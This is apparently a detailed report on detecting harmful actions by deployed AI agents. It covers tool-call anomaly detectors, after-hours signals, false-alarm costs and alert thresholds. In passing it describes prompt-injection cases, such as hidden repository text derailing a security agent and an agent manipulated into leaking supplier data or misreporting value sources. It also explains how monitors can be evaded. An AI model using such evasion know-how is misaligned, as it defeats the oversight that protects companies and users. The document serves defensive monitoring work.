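TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues presented in October 2025, works from a record of runs known to be normal. It avoids treating every harmless reordering of tool calls as new, and it also checks whether the content of the calls makes sense. In the hospital example, the agent fetches a list of recognised symptoms, asks which departments suit the patient, and then requests a checklist from each department.

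1. **Recover the hierarchy.** The software assigns each tool to a level, according to where it appears in normal runs. The symptom list is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. The agent sometimes contacts orthopaedics before psychiatry and sometimes after, so both are on level 3.
2. **Split the runs.** A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both departments. The software splits this run into two shorter paths, each of which starts with the symptom list and the recommendation and ends with one department. The result is the same whichever department the agent contacts first.
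3. **Learn the conditions.** A language model summarises the circumstances in which each path occurs. It might find that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. **Check the structure.** The software splits a new run in the same way and flags it if any path is unfamiliar, for instance because the agent contacted orthopaedics before it looked up the symptoms.
5. **Check the meaning.** If every path is familiar, a language model compares the details with the learned conditions. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

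The benefit of splitting grows with the number of independent steps. An agent can contact three departments in six different orders, but they all reduce to the same three paths. When the researchers removed the hierarchy, the F1 score in the hospital scenario fell from 0.965 to 0.756. F1 combines precision and detection rate into a single number and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

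The other scenario is a purchasing agent at a car manufacturer, which identifies the right division for a request, checks the size of the budget and submits the proposal. Each scenario has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unfamiliar path, and the rest follow a familiar path with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model.

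| Result | Hospital | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| Precision | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Detection rate | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Unfamiliar paths detected, of 150 | 141 | 150 |
| Familiar paths with wrong content detected, of 150 | 148 | 130 |
| False-positive rate, calculated | About 3% | About 7% |

The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing, but these appear to be swapped. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate. Its other figures are consistent with a test of 300 normal runs per scenario, in which TraceAegis flagged about 10 normal runs in healthcare and 21 in purchasing. At the example company, those rates would produce roughly 330 and 700 false alarms a day.

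The choice of language model also has a large effect. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 36% in the hospital scenario. In purchasing, that version detected all 150 unfamiliar paths but only 64 of the 150 familiar paths with wrong content. The structural check is therefore more dependable than the check on meaning, but the supplier leak follows a familiar path, so only the check on meaning could detect it.

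That check is deliberately lenient, requiring only one similar item in each set of conditions and ignoring extra items. This reduces false alarms, but an email sent to both the right supplier and a thief might pass. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so if the normal examples include a harmful run, it could accept similar runs indefinitely.

The test at the technology company used an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Testers created 140 runs with an abnormal path, and TraceAegis detected 132, or 94.3%. In one attack, hidden text in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it tested the code, which left the report incomplete or wrong. This test is better evidence than the two invented scenarios because the company really used the agent. But the paper gives no false-positive rate for it, so we can't tell how many alerts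 the staff would have to read on a normal day.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. TraceAegis builds the templates itself, but someone still has to supply known-normal runs for every type of agent, and probably again after a major release.

### Agent-Sentry: adding the source of each value

Sequeira and Iqbal published Agent-Sentry in March 2026. It combines the order of calls with the source of each argument, which the ordering rule for exports lacked. It runs up to three layers of checks before allowing the agent to send, change or delete anything.

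The first layer ignores the wording of emails and web pages. It considers which tools the agent has used and whether each value came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. The researchers built two versions:

- The learned version calculates 17 measurements for each action, such as the share of its arguments that came from untrusted sources. It learns from labelled examples of both harmless actions and attacks.
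- The rule-based version has 11 simple tests. One gives a warning if the previous action has never come before this one in a harmless session. Another gives a warning if a step is missing that came before the action in at least 80% of harmless sessions.

The rule-based version blocks only on combinations of warnings that occurred in attacks and never in harmless sessions, because a single warning was too unreliable to act on. A new pair of tools therefore counts as evidence but does not trigger a block on its own.

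The second layer allows an ambiguous action if values such as recipients and account numbers appeared in earlier harmless sessions and come from a trusted source. Otherwise, a language model compares the action with the user's request. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill in an untrusted file that contains a new account number. The payment would fail both conditions even though the user requested it.

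The researchers generated 3,299 harmless sessions and 2,081 successful injections across seven agents that do work such as banking, travel and shopping. They also tested Agent-Sentry on the original tasks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Test | Version | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the researchers' own benchmark | Learned | 3.6% | 96.8% |
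| Same | Rules | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| Original tasks, after training on the researchers' benchmark | Learned | 35.6% | 90.9% |
| Same | Rules | 20.9% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks, with the same sessions used for training and testing | Rules | 4.9% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract quotes the last row, which measures how well the rules fit the sessions they were learned from, so it doesn't show how well they would perform on new sessions.

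The most informative result is the rise in the learned version's rate from 3.6% on the researchers' own benchmark to 35.6% on the original tasks. Both tests used the same agents, tools and data, and only the tasks differed. In the benchmark, users usually stated at least one important detail, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, they left all such details to a file or message, so harmless actions looked more like injections. Some tasks also involved new sequences of tools. The original tasks provided only 126 harmless sessions, so the exact rate is uncertain, but such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

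At the example company, the change would increase the number of harmless sessions affected each day from 360 to about 3,560. The consequences are also worse than those of an alert, because Agent-Sentry blocks the action. The agent could stop working for an employee who started writing requests in a different style.

The researchers acknowledge two further weaknesses in Agent-Sentry. It relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from, which an injected instruction could corrupt. Agent-Sentry compares the reported sources with the text of earlier results, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. It also cannot reliably stop the payment of a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the thief's account number, because the user asked the agent to pay the invoice and the payment follows the usual steps.

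### What tidy workflows leave out

All three systems learned from agents with well-defined jobs. The hospital agent follows a fixed workflow, and each application in the LumiMAS tests does one thing, such as planning a seven-day trip. Sequeira and Iqbal limit Agent-Sentry to agents with a specific use and exclude general assistants. Because such agents have a usual order of tool calls, a departure from it is meaningful.

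A general assistant may arrange a meeting in one session and analyse a spreadsheet in the next. Many of the tool-call sequences in its record will never recur, so a new sequence is weak evidence of harm. The benchmarks can't show how many false alarms such an agent would cause. Its users would keep inventing tasks and its owners would keep adding tools, and the results for unfamiliar tasks and for the weather tool suggest that either change can overwhelm a detector with false alarms.

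More realistic evidence is scarce. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security. Only 4.7% of them dealt with weaknesses in agents' actions, such as tool misuse. The reviewers also scored the papers on four quality criteria, and real-world applicability had the lowest average, at 2.9 out of 5.

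For open-ended agents, the assigned task is a better guide than past sequences of tool calls, but checking actions against it isn't yet dependable. Sequeira and Iqbal's language-model check, used alone with carefully tuned instructions, allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%.

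## After-hours activity: when the clock is informative

Every log entry has a timestamp, so an after-hours rule doesn't need the language model and carefully tuned instructions required to compare an agent's actions with its task. That makes it an obvious rule to copy from staff monitoring, but even for people, after-hours activity is a useful sign of only some kinds of harm.

### How good the sign is in people

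The U.S. Secret Service and CERT examined U.S. insider incidents from 1996 to 2002 in four reports. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) added cases up to 2007 and sorted 190 incidents by type.

| Incidents | Number | Share outside working hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or changes to data for money | 77 | 5% | Cappelli and colleagues |
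| Theft of information for a new job or business | 24 | A minority | Cappelli and colleagues |
| Sabotage | 80 | Most | Cappelli and colleagues |
| Sabotage, earlier study | 49 | 58% | U.S. Secret Service and CERT |
| All types, banking and finance | 23 | 30% | U.S. Secret Service and CERT |
| All types, government | 36 | 21% at most | U.S. Secret Service and CERT |
| All types, IT and telecommunications | 52 | 49% | U.S. Secret Service and CERT |

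The banking figure is easy to misquote because the study's press release, the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004), gives a single figure of 83% for incidents that took place on the premises and during business hours. The report itself gives separate figures of 83% for incidents on the premises and 70% for incidents during normal working hours.

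The mix of crimes probably accounts for much of the difference between industries. Fifteen of the 23 banking incidents were fraud, while more than half of those in IT and telecommunications involved sabotage. Fraudsters usually act while they are at work, when altering records looks normal. Most saboteurs had already left the organisation and connected from elsewhere. In the IT study, 88% of the insiders who used remote access were former employees. In these cases, a login by a former employee was a stronger clue than the late hour.

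Some thefts do fit the familiar picture of an employee copying files after hours. In one of the IT cases, a product developer stayed late two days before resigning and downloaded hundreds of confidential files from projects he didn't work on. His employer found out only after he had left, when it noticed how many files he had deleted from his computer.

A later paper, *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* (Flynn, Clark and colleagues, 2013), gives more detail on sabotage but has very little data. Of its 46 cases, only 17 had information on both where the insider acted and whether it was during normal hours. In nine of those, the insider acted remotely and outside normal hours. Only seven cases had a specific time of day, and four of those attacks took place in the six hours before midnight. No attack with a known starting day began on a Saturday.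 The paper describes its results as inconclusive.

All of these studies rely on incidents that somebody discovered, and several reuse the same cases. They also omit a figure that the security team needs, which is how much harmless work happens after hours. The value of the sign depends on the ratio between the two:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful activity after hours / share of harmless activity after hours

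If 5% of ordinary staff activity falls outside working hours, an after-hours session has about 12 times the usual odds of being sabotage (58 / 5). Its odds of being theft or fraud for money are unchanged (5 / 5 = 1).

### Why the plain rule fails for agents

Of the 168 hours in a week, 128 fall outside a 40-hour working week, so an agent that works evenly around the clock does 76% of its work after hours. If the example company's agents worked this way, a rule that flags after-hours activity would raise about 7,600 alerts a day on average.

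If harmful sessions were spread over time in the same way as harmless ones, the rule would flag 76% of both, which is no better than flagging 76% of sessions at random. The likelihood ratio would be 76 / 76, or 1. With one harmful session in 10,000, one alert in 10,000 would be about a harmful session, so the team would learn nothing from the clock.

The rule would be almost as weak against an attacker who always acted after hours. The ratio would rise to 100 / 76, or about 1.3, and precision to 1.3 in 10,000. In general, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of the agent's harmless sessions that fall after hours.

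This limit is much less restrictive for agents that people start by hand. If clerks start nearly all of the 40 invoice agents' 2,000 daily sessions and only 2% fall outside working hours, the rule would raise 40 false alarms a day. If half of the harmful sessions fell outside working hours, a harmful session would be 25 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger the rule. The hour is much less informative for an agent that serves website visitors. The thieves who used the Drift chat agent's token exported Cloudflare's data on a Sunday, when a chat agent would be working anyway.

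Hunt and the Exabeam executive in TechRadar both discuss agents' working hours, but neither gives figures on when agents run or how long their sessions last. A company can calculate both from its own logs. If more than half of an agent's harmless sessions fall after hours, the ratio must be below 2, and the plain rule isn't worth using for that agent.

### Timing signals that can still help

Five other signals use the time of an action without assuming that agents run only during office hours. They are based on reasoning about how agents start, work and stop rather than on tests on agent logs. Before switching one on, the team should count how often it would have fired on past sessions.

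| Signal | Log fields it needs | Harmless events that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the agent's own schedule | Agent and version, start time, schedule in force | Clock changes, delayed batch jobs, reruns after a failure |
| Activity with no triggering request | Session, trigger and its reference number, parent session | Retries, queued messages, maintenance scripts |
| Action while the person it serves is absent | Person, permissions used, the person's sign-ins, time zone and leave | Travel, long background tasks, reports scheduled in advance |
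| Work after the task is finished | Session, time of completion, time of each later call | Saving notes, clean-up, retries of a failed delivery |
| Change of pace | Start and end of each call, model version, size of the task | Slow networks, a faster model, large batches |

**An agent's own schedule.** An average is a poor summary of an agent's usual hours because the clock is circular. The average of 23:00 and 01:00, for example, is noon. The team can instead count the agent's sessions in each of the 168 hours of the week. An invoice agent has 1,400 sessions in 28 days. If they all fall within the same 40 working hours of the week, each of those hours has about 35 sessions, and a session at 03:00 on Sunday is clearly unusual. An agent that runs once a day leaves at least 140 of the 168 hours empty over the same 28 days, so it is better to compare it with its written schedule.

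Daylight saving time can cause a burst of false alarms. A job set for 09:00 in London starts at 08:00 UTC in summer and 09:00 UTC in winter. If the baseline uses only UTC, every such job will seem to change its schedule on the same day.

A schedule can also conceal harm. In one of the banking cases, an employee who had quit over his bonus had planted a program timed to cause as much disruption as possible, and it deleted 10 billion files. Somebody could give an agent a harmful task in the afternoon and schedule it to run at night. The run would match the schedule, so the log should also record who created or changed each scheduled task, and when.

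**No triggering request.** Activity that nobody requested, such as the earlier database query with no matching session, is suspicious at any hour and may mean a key was stolen. The team should match activity to requests by reference number, not by time. The example company's 10,000 daily sessions start about nine seconds apart on average, so almost any stray query will happen close to an unrelated request. This check won't catch prompt injection when the session begins with a genuine request, as in the supplier leak.

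An agent may work at any hour, including when the clerk it serves is off duty. If the agent uses her permissions while she is on leave, the team can check whether she set up the task beforehand. An approval in her name is stronger evidence of a problem. If the log shows that she approved a payment at 02:40, when she had no active sign-in, someone may have stolen her account or bypassed the approval step. She might also be travelling, and Flynn and colleagues note that people who work with international teams may have good reason to connect at any hour. Checking leave records intrudes on staff privacy, so it makes sense to do this only for important actions.

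Suppose the invoice agent tells the clerk at 14:07 that it has answered the supplier, then queries the supplier table again at 14:31 for no obvious purpose. A rule that flags activity after the task ends would catch this, but agents often save notes or delete temporary files after they answer, so the rule needs a short grace period and a list of expected clean-up calls. If 1% of harmless sessions still broke the rule, the company would have 100 false alarms a day. The framework should record the completion time independently of the agent, because a manipulated agent could avoid the alert by delaying its closing message.

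A change in an agent's pace can be a sign of misuse. A thief typing queries by hand may take minutes between steps that the agent completes in seconds, while a script may send hundreds of requests in a minute. The team should measure the time between calls as well as their number, so that not every large task triggers an alert. A new model or a slow network will usually affect many agents at once, so comparing an agent with its copies removes some false alarms. An attacker can match the agent's usual pace, but a large export then takes longer, which gives the company more time to notice.

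### How long harm can continue before a person looks

Even if harm is no more likely at night, the clock also shows how long an agent could continue doing damage before anyone intervened. If the security team works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and deals with every alert as soon as it is at work, harm that starts at 17:00 on Tuesday can continue for 16 hours, and harm that starts at 17:00 on Friday can continue for 64. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, within that longer gap.

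If harm is equally likely to start at any moment outside working hours, the average wait is 20 hours:

(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 128) = 20

The gaps are squared because a longer gap contains more times when harm could start and makes the average wait longer. The 2 is there because harm starts, on average, halfway through a gap.

If a compromised refund agent can approve ten £200 refunds an hour, it can pay out £32,000 on a weeknight or £128,000 over a weekend. The chance of compromise may be no higher at night, but the possible loss is larger because nobody is there to stop the agent.

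That justifies tighter limits at night and at weekends, provided they work without a person. A more sensitive alert doesn't help if nobody reads it until Monday. The company could cap the agent's total refunds between human reviews at £5,000 and hold anything above that for approval. This would limit its loss before the next review to £5,000, however long the gap.

Flynn and colleagues propose a similar measure for people. In their example, an employee who is angry about bonuses goes drinking, connects from home at 2 am and deletes critical data. A ban on remote access between 10 pm and 5 am, with exceptions a supervisor can authorise, would have stopped him that night. They acknowledge that such limits can obstruct legitimate work and damage trust, and that an insider can wait until morning.

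An attacker can evade an after-hours alert by waiting until working hours. Waiting is less of a problem for a limit meant to ensure that someone is present, because the attacker then has to act while the team is at work. The delay may also give an angry employee time to reconsider. An agent following a planted instruction would probably do the same thing in the morning, so the delay helps only if somebody examines the held action.

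Staff may not look for suspicious activity even when they are at work. About a third of the thefts and frauds committed for money that Cappelli and colleagues studied lasted more than a year, even though nearly all of those insiders acted during working hours. The thieves who took Cloudflare's Salesforce data first signed in on a Tuesday and still had access on Sunday. One insider in the U.S. Secret Service and CERT banking study avoided the ends of months, quarters and years because he knew audits were most likely then.

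Limits should depend on whether someone is reviewing the agent's work. They should apply on a public holiday or when the only analyst is ill, and they can be looser when a night shift is reading alerts. Some reviews should happen at unannounced times so that an insider can't plan around them.

The main drawback of holding sessions until staff return is that it delays harmless work. Many batch jobs run at night because the systems are quiet, and a support agent may be busiest at night if its customers are in another time zone. The example company's sessions are spread evenly, so if it held 1% of them from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 270 tasks would be waiting when staff returned. It should hold only actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as large refunds, deletions and exports to new recipients. It needs someone on call for urgent actions that nobody can reverse.

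## What false alarms cost, and where to set the threshold

Holding an agent's action until somebody approves it only works if that person isn't already busy with false alarms. Because harm is rare and most alerts are false, the security team has to decide how likely harm must be to justify investigating an alert, and set a higher threshold for stopping an agent.

### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

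In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through this problem for a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 come from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of just 66%.

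The same calculation works for agents. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, *N* × *b* are harmful, and *N* × *b* × *d* of those raise an alert. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) sessions are harmless, and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those raise one too. Dividing the first group of alerts by the total gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

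precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Suppose the example company has one harmful session every ten days. It runs 100,000 sessions in that time, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The bulk-export alert described earlier detects 60% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

(0.00001 × 0.6) / (0.00001 × 0.6 + 0.99999 × 0.01) = 0.06%

The team receives 100 false alerts a day and 0.06 true ones, or one true alert about every 17 days. If each alert takes 30 minutes to investigate, the work takes 50 hours a day and requires more than six people on eight-hour shifts. They would investigate nearly 1,700 false alarms for each true alert.

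| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the alert detects 60% | Precision if it detects 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.0006% | 0.06 | 50% | 63% |

Perfect detection less than doubles the precision, while each tenfold cut in false positives multiplies it several times. Axelsson likewise concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

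For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 6 per million sessions. That rate is hard to achieve and hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company would need to run the detector on about 500,000 harmless sessions, or 50 days' worth, without a false alarm.

The meaning of a vendor's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per session. At 1% per call, the example company would get 1,000 false alarms a day from its 100,000 calls. If each session had ten calls and errors were independent, nearly 10% of harmless sessions would raise at least one alert.

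Axelsson assumed his base rate, and he calls such probabilities "subjective". He also treated every intrusion as a single event of fixed size. An intruder who stays for weeks, or who splits an export over 40 sessions, gives a detector many more chances to catch them.

### Flag rates on working agents

Some companies have published figures on how often their monitors flag working agents, but these are not false-positive rates.

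Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Uber, describe in *ADR* a detector for coding assistants on Uber employees' laptops. It processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, about as many as the example company has. One language model screens each session, and a second, which has access to company policies and the tools' source code, examines the suspicious ones.

Analysts labelled 34% of the resulting alerts as real problems and 49% as false positives. The other 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, most of it carried out by the company's own security testers. Many of the false positives came from complicated but legitimate sessions, such as those analysing a large codebase.

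A precision of 34% is far better than 0.06%, but the two figures concern different kinds of harm. The most common real problem at Uber was an exposed password or key, which happens much more often than the leaks in the example. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Li and colleagues don't give the total number of alerts. If there were 20 alerts a day, about ten would be false, or 0.1% of sessions. If there were 200, the rate would be about 1%.

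On the researchers' own benchmark, the detector raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, while three competing detectors wrongly flagged between 11.5% and 15.3% of them. With only 260 tasks, though, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean 110 false alarms a day at the example company. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the same detector wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

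AI developers report lower figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what they have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Even if every flag were false, the false-positive rate would be at most about 0.2%, assuming nearly all transcripts are harmless. That would still mean up to 20 false alarms a day at the example company. Anthropic's staff read only about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, after software has filtered and summarised them.

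OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. SecurityBrief New Zealand puts this at about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs over five months. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

A low flag rate is no use if the monitor misses harm. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

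### What the team pays for false alarms

The easiest effect of false alarms to measure is the time they take from analysts, and many teams are already short of time. The Microsoft blog post *Mitigating insider risks in the age of AI* (Borges, 2025) reports that organisations receive an average of 66 data-security alerts a day and that teams have time to review 63% of them. A footnote attributes both figures to Microsoft's (2024) announcement of its annual Data Security Index, a multinational survey of data-security professionals that the company commissions (Microsoft, *Data Security Index Report 2024*, 2024).

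The figures are therefore survey answers about data-security alerts in general, not measurements of alerts about agents. Borges uses them to promote an AI tool that sorts alerts. In a video for the same tool, Microsoft says "nearly a third" of alerts go uninvestigated, but a review rate of 63% would leave 37% uninvestigated.

For an earlier edition of the index, Microsoft surveyed more than 800 security professionals and found an average of 59 data-security incidents in a year, a fifth of them severe. At 66 alerts a day, an organisation gets about 24,000 a year, so if each incident raised one alert, about one alert in 400 would concern an incident. This is only an order-of-magnitude check on how rare harm is, because the figures come from different years and an incident can raise several alerts or none.

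The team will miss harmful sessions if it doesn't read the alerts they trigger. If an alert rule flags 60% of harmful sessions and the team reviews 63% of its alerts in no particular order, it will investigate only 38% of harmful sessions. Investigators also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly, though they could rarely justify their decisions correctly. At that accuracy, the example company would recognise about 31% of its harmful sessions.

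The same error rate does more damage among harmless sessions. If analysts wrongly confirmed 17% of the 100 daily false alarms, they would report 17 false leaks a day at a company that has one real leak every ten days. A second reader would catch some of these mistakes, but reviews would take longer.

A true alert can also fail because nobody believes it. In 2013, thieves stole customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target, although a new $1.6 million detection system had raised an alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

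Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate, and it combines two kinds of alert. Some alarms are wrong, while others, which one interviewee called "benign triggers", correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, one company sold a product called a "drop table", and its orders kept setting off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data.

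This distinction may help explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues report that the analysts interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a significant problem. An analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alarm would report far fewer false positives than one who counts every alarm that wasted time. An invoice agent's monthly accounts export is a benign trigger. It takes as long to investigate as any other false alarm, but the remedy is a written exception for that job rather than a better detector.

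If an alert also pauses the agent, each false alarm delays harmless work. With the office-hours security team in the earlier example, a paused session would wait about 15 hours on average, so a hundred false alarms a day would add about 1,500 hours of delay. Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Pistillo and colleagues.

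Staff who are tired of interruptions may switch off part of the system. Target's security staff had disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically, and Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses that might disrupt the business. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) write that operators often disable or bypass security policies instead of adapting them, but they are discussing restrictions built into operating systems and give no figure for how often this happens.

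How many false alarms people will tolerate is uncertain. Axelsson found no experiments on this question in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also repeats advice from 1948 that a burglar should attack an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

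False alarms also reduce staff privacy, because analysts may have to read staff's instructions to the agent. With 100 false alarms a day across 200 agents, analysts would read one harmless session from each agent every other day, on average. Uber removes passwords and keys from its records where possible and lets only security staff see the records, but it keeps them for 13 months. Pseudonyms like those in Purview help less when the text itself identifies the writer. Reducing false alarms would protect staff more directly than these measures.

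### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that a session is harmful, given everything the team knows about it. Acting on a harmless session wastes an amount *C*. Acting on a harmful one averts a loss *L*, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. The expected gain from acting is

p × L − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the averted loss is $50,000. An investigation costs $50, so it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. Stopping the agent costs $10,000 because clerks have to do its work by hand, so the threshold for stopping it is 10,000 / 60,000, or about 16.7%. An alert with a probability of harm between these two thresholds therefore justifies an investigation but not a shutdown.

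The shutdown threshold depends on how *L* is defined. If the cost of stopping a harmful agent has not already been subtracted from the $50,000, the rule becomes *p* > *C* / *L*, and the threshold rises to 20%. The investigation threshold stays at 0.1%.

We can also use the formula to judge whether an alert is worth having. The table does this for the bulk-export alert and for the version that requires untrusted input before the export. The second version has a detection rate of 54% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

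| Alert | False alarms a day | Precision | Cost of investigation a day | Average loss averted a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | 100 | 0.06% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Bulk export after untrusted input | 30 | 0.18% | $1,500 | $2,700 |

The narrower alert saves more money than it costs, but the plain alert loses money. The 70 daily alerts that the extra condition removes have a precision of only about 0.009%, so investigating one prevents about $4 of losses on average. But if one of them involves an export that could cost the company $1 million, the break-even precision falls to 0.005% and that alert is worth investigating.

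The likelihood ratio, here the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, gives the same result more quickly. The odds of harm start at about 1 to 100,000 and must reach 1 to 1,000 to justify an investigation, so an alert needs a ratio of at least 100. The plain bulk-export alert has a ratio of 60 and the narrower one has a ratio of 180, so only the narrower one justifies an investigation. Stopping the agent requires odds of 1 to 5, so it needs a ratio of 20,000, which usually takes several signals together.

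### Unknown base rates, large losses and limited time

These results depend on how often harmful sessions occur, which the company probably doesn't know. With the costs above, the narrower alert breaks even at one harmful session every 18 days, and the plain alert at one every six days. If there were only one every 100 days, neither alert would break even.

Estimating the base rate of harmful sessions from experience takes a long time. Suppose an alert that detects 60% of harmful sessions finds none in 100 days. The true rate could still be as high as one harmful session every 20 days, because at that rate the alert would find nothing about 5% of the time. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an analyst who read two random sessions a day would find a harmful one about every 137 years. It is more realistic to repeat the calculation with several plausible base rates and check whether the decision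 changes.

The averted loss is just as uncertain because a few very large incidents can dominate the average. If 99 harmful sessions in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $4 million, the average is about $50,000. But a company that has had ten incidents has a 90% chance of never having seen a large one. If it hasn't, it would probably estimate *L* at $10,000 and set its investigation threshold at 0.5%, which is five times too high.

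Larger datasets haven't settled how much cyber incidents cost. Ciocarlie and colleagues cite annual estimates ranging from 0.001% to 9% of global GDP. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

Investigating may avert much less than the full loss if the team acts too late, as it probably would with an export as quick as the one from Cloudflare. If investigating averts the loss in half of the harmful cases, *L* falls to $25,000 and the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

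A firm can respond to a signal immediately, after a wait, or not at all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set the waiting time. Waiting may bring more evidence, but it is dangerous when the agent's next action can't be undone.

Even if every estimate were right, the team might not have time to investigate all the alerts above the threshold. Investigating one alert would then mean leaving another unread, so the real cost is the value of investigating that other alert, which may be far more than $50. The team should rank alerts by the probability of harm multiplied by the loss the team could avert, adjust for how long each takes to investigate, and work down from the top.

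Suppose two analysts can investigate a combined 32 alerts a day. With the plain bulk-export alert, they would read about a third of the queue in random order and find one harmful session roughly every 52 days. With the narrower alert, which has a lower detection rate, they could read every alert and find one harmful session about every 19 days, nearly three times as often.

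## Combining signals and responding to an alert

The narrower bulk-export alert is worth running because it combines two signals, the export and the untrusted input before it. A third or fourth signal can raise the estimated probability of harm enough to justify stronger action, as long as the team knows how much evidence each signal adds beyond the others.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The table gives the likelihood ratios of four signals. Each ratio is the share of harmful sessions that show the signal divided by the share of harmless sessions that show it. The percentages are invented, and the last row assumes that agents work evenly around the clock.

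| Signal | Share of harmful sessions | Share of harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| First use of a tool | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Untrusted input before the export | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| After-hours activity | 76% | 76% | 1 |

To update the odds of harm, the team multiplies them by the ratio:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

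The example company's starting odds are 1 to 100,000. A bulk export alone raises the probability to 0.06%, and the first use of a tool alone raises it to 0.05%. Both are below the 0.1% needed for an investigation.

Suppose the invoice agent sends the list of 3,000 suppliers and then deletes the supplier's email with a tool it has never used before. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 60 × 50 = 3,000. The odds are then 3,000 to 100,000, so the probability is 2.9%. The agent also read an outsider's email before the export, which triples the odds and brings the probability to 8.3%. The probability would be the same if all this happened at three in the morning.

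That is easily enough to justify an investigation, but only half of the 16.7% needed to stop the agent. One more good signal would be enough. Suppose that in 50% of such harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones, the recipient's address appears only in the untrusted email. Finding this would multiply the odds of harm by 10 and raise the probability to 47%.

The absence of a signal also changes the estimate. If the team checks for untrusted input and finds none, the ratio is 10% / 70%, or about 0.14, and the estimate falls from 2.9% to 0.4%.

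An alert that required the export, the new tool and the untrusted input together would detect only 13.5% of harmful sessions (60% × 25% × 90%). Alerting on any combination that passes the threshold is better. A session with an export after untrusted input still has a 0.14% probability of being harmful when the agent used no new tool.

### When signals share a cause

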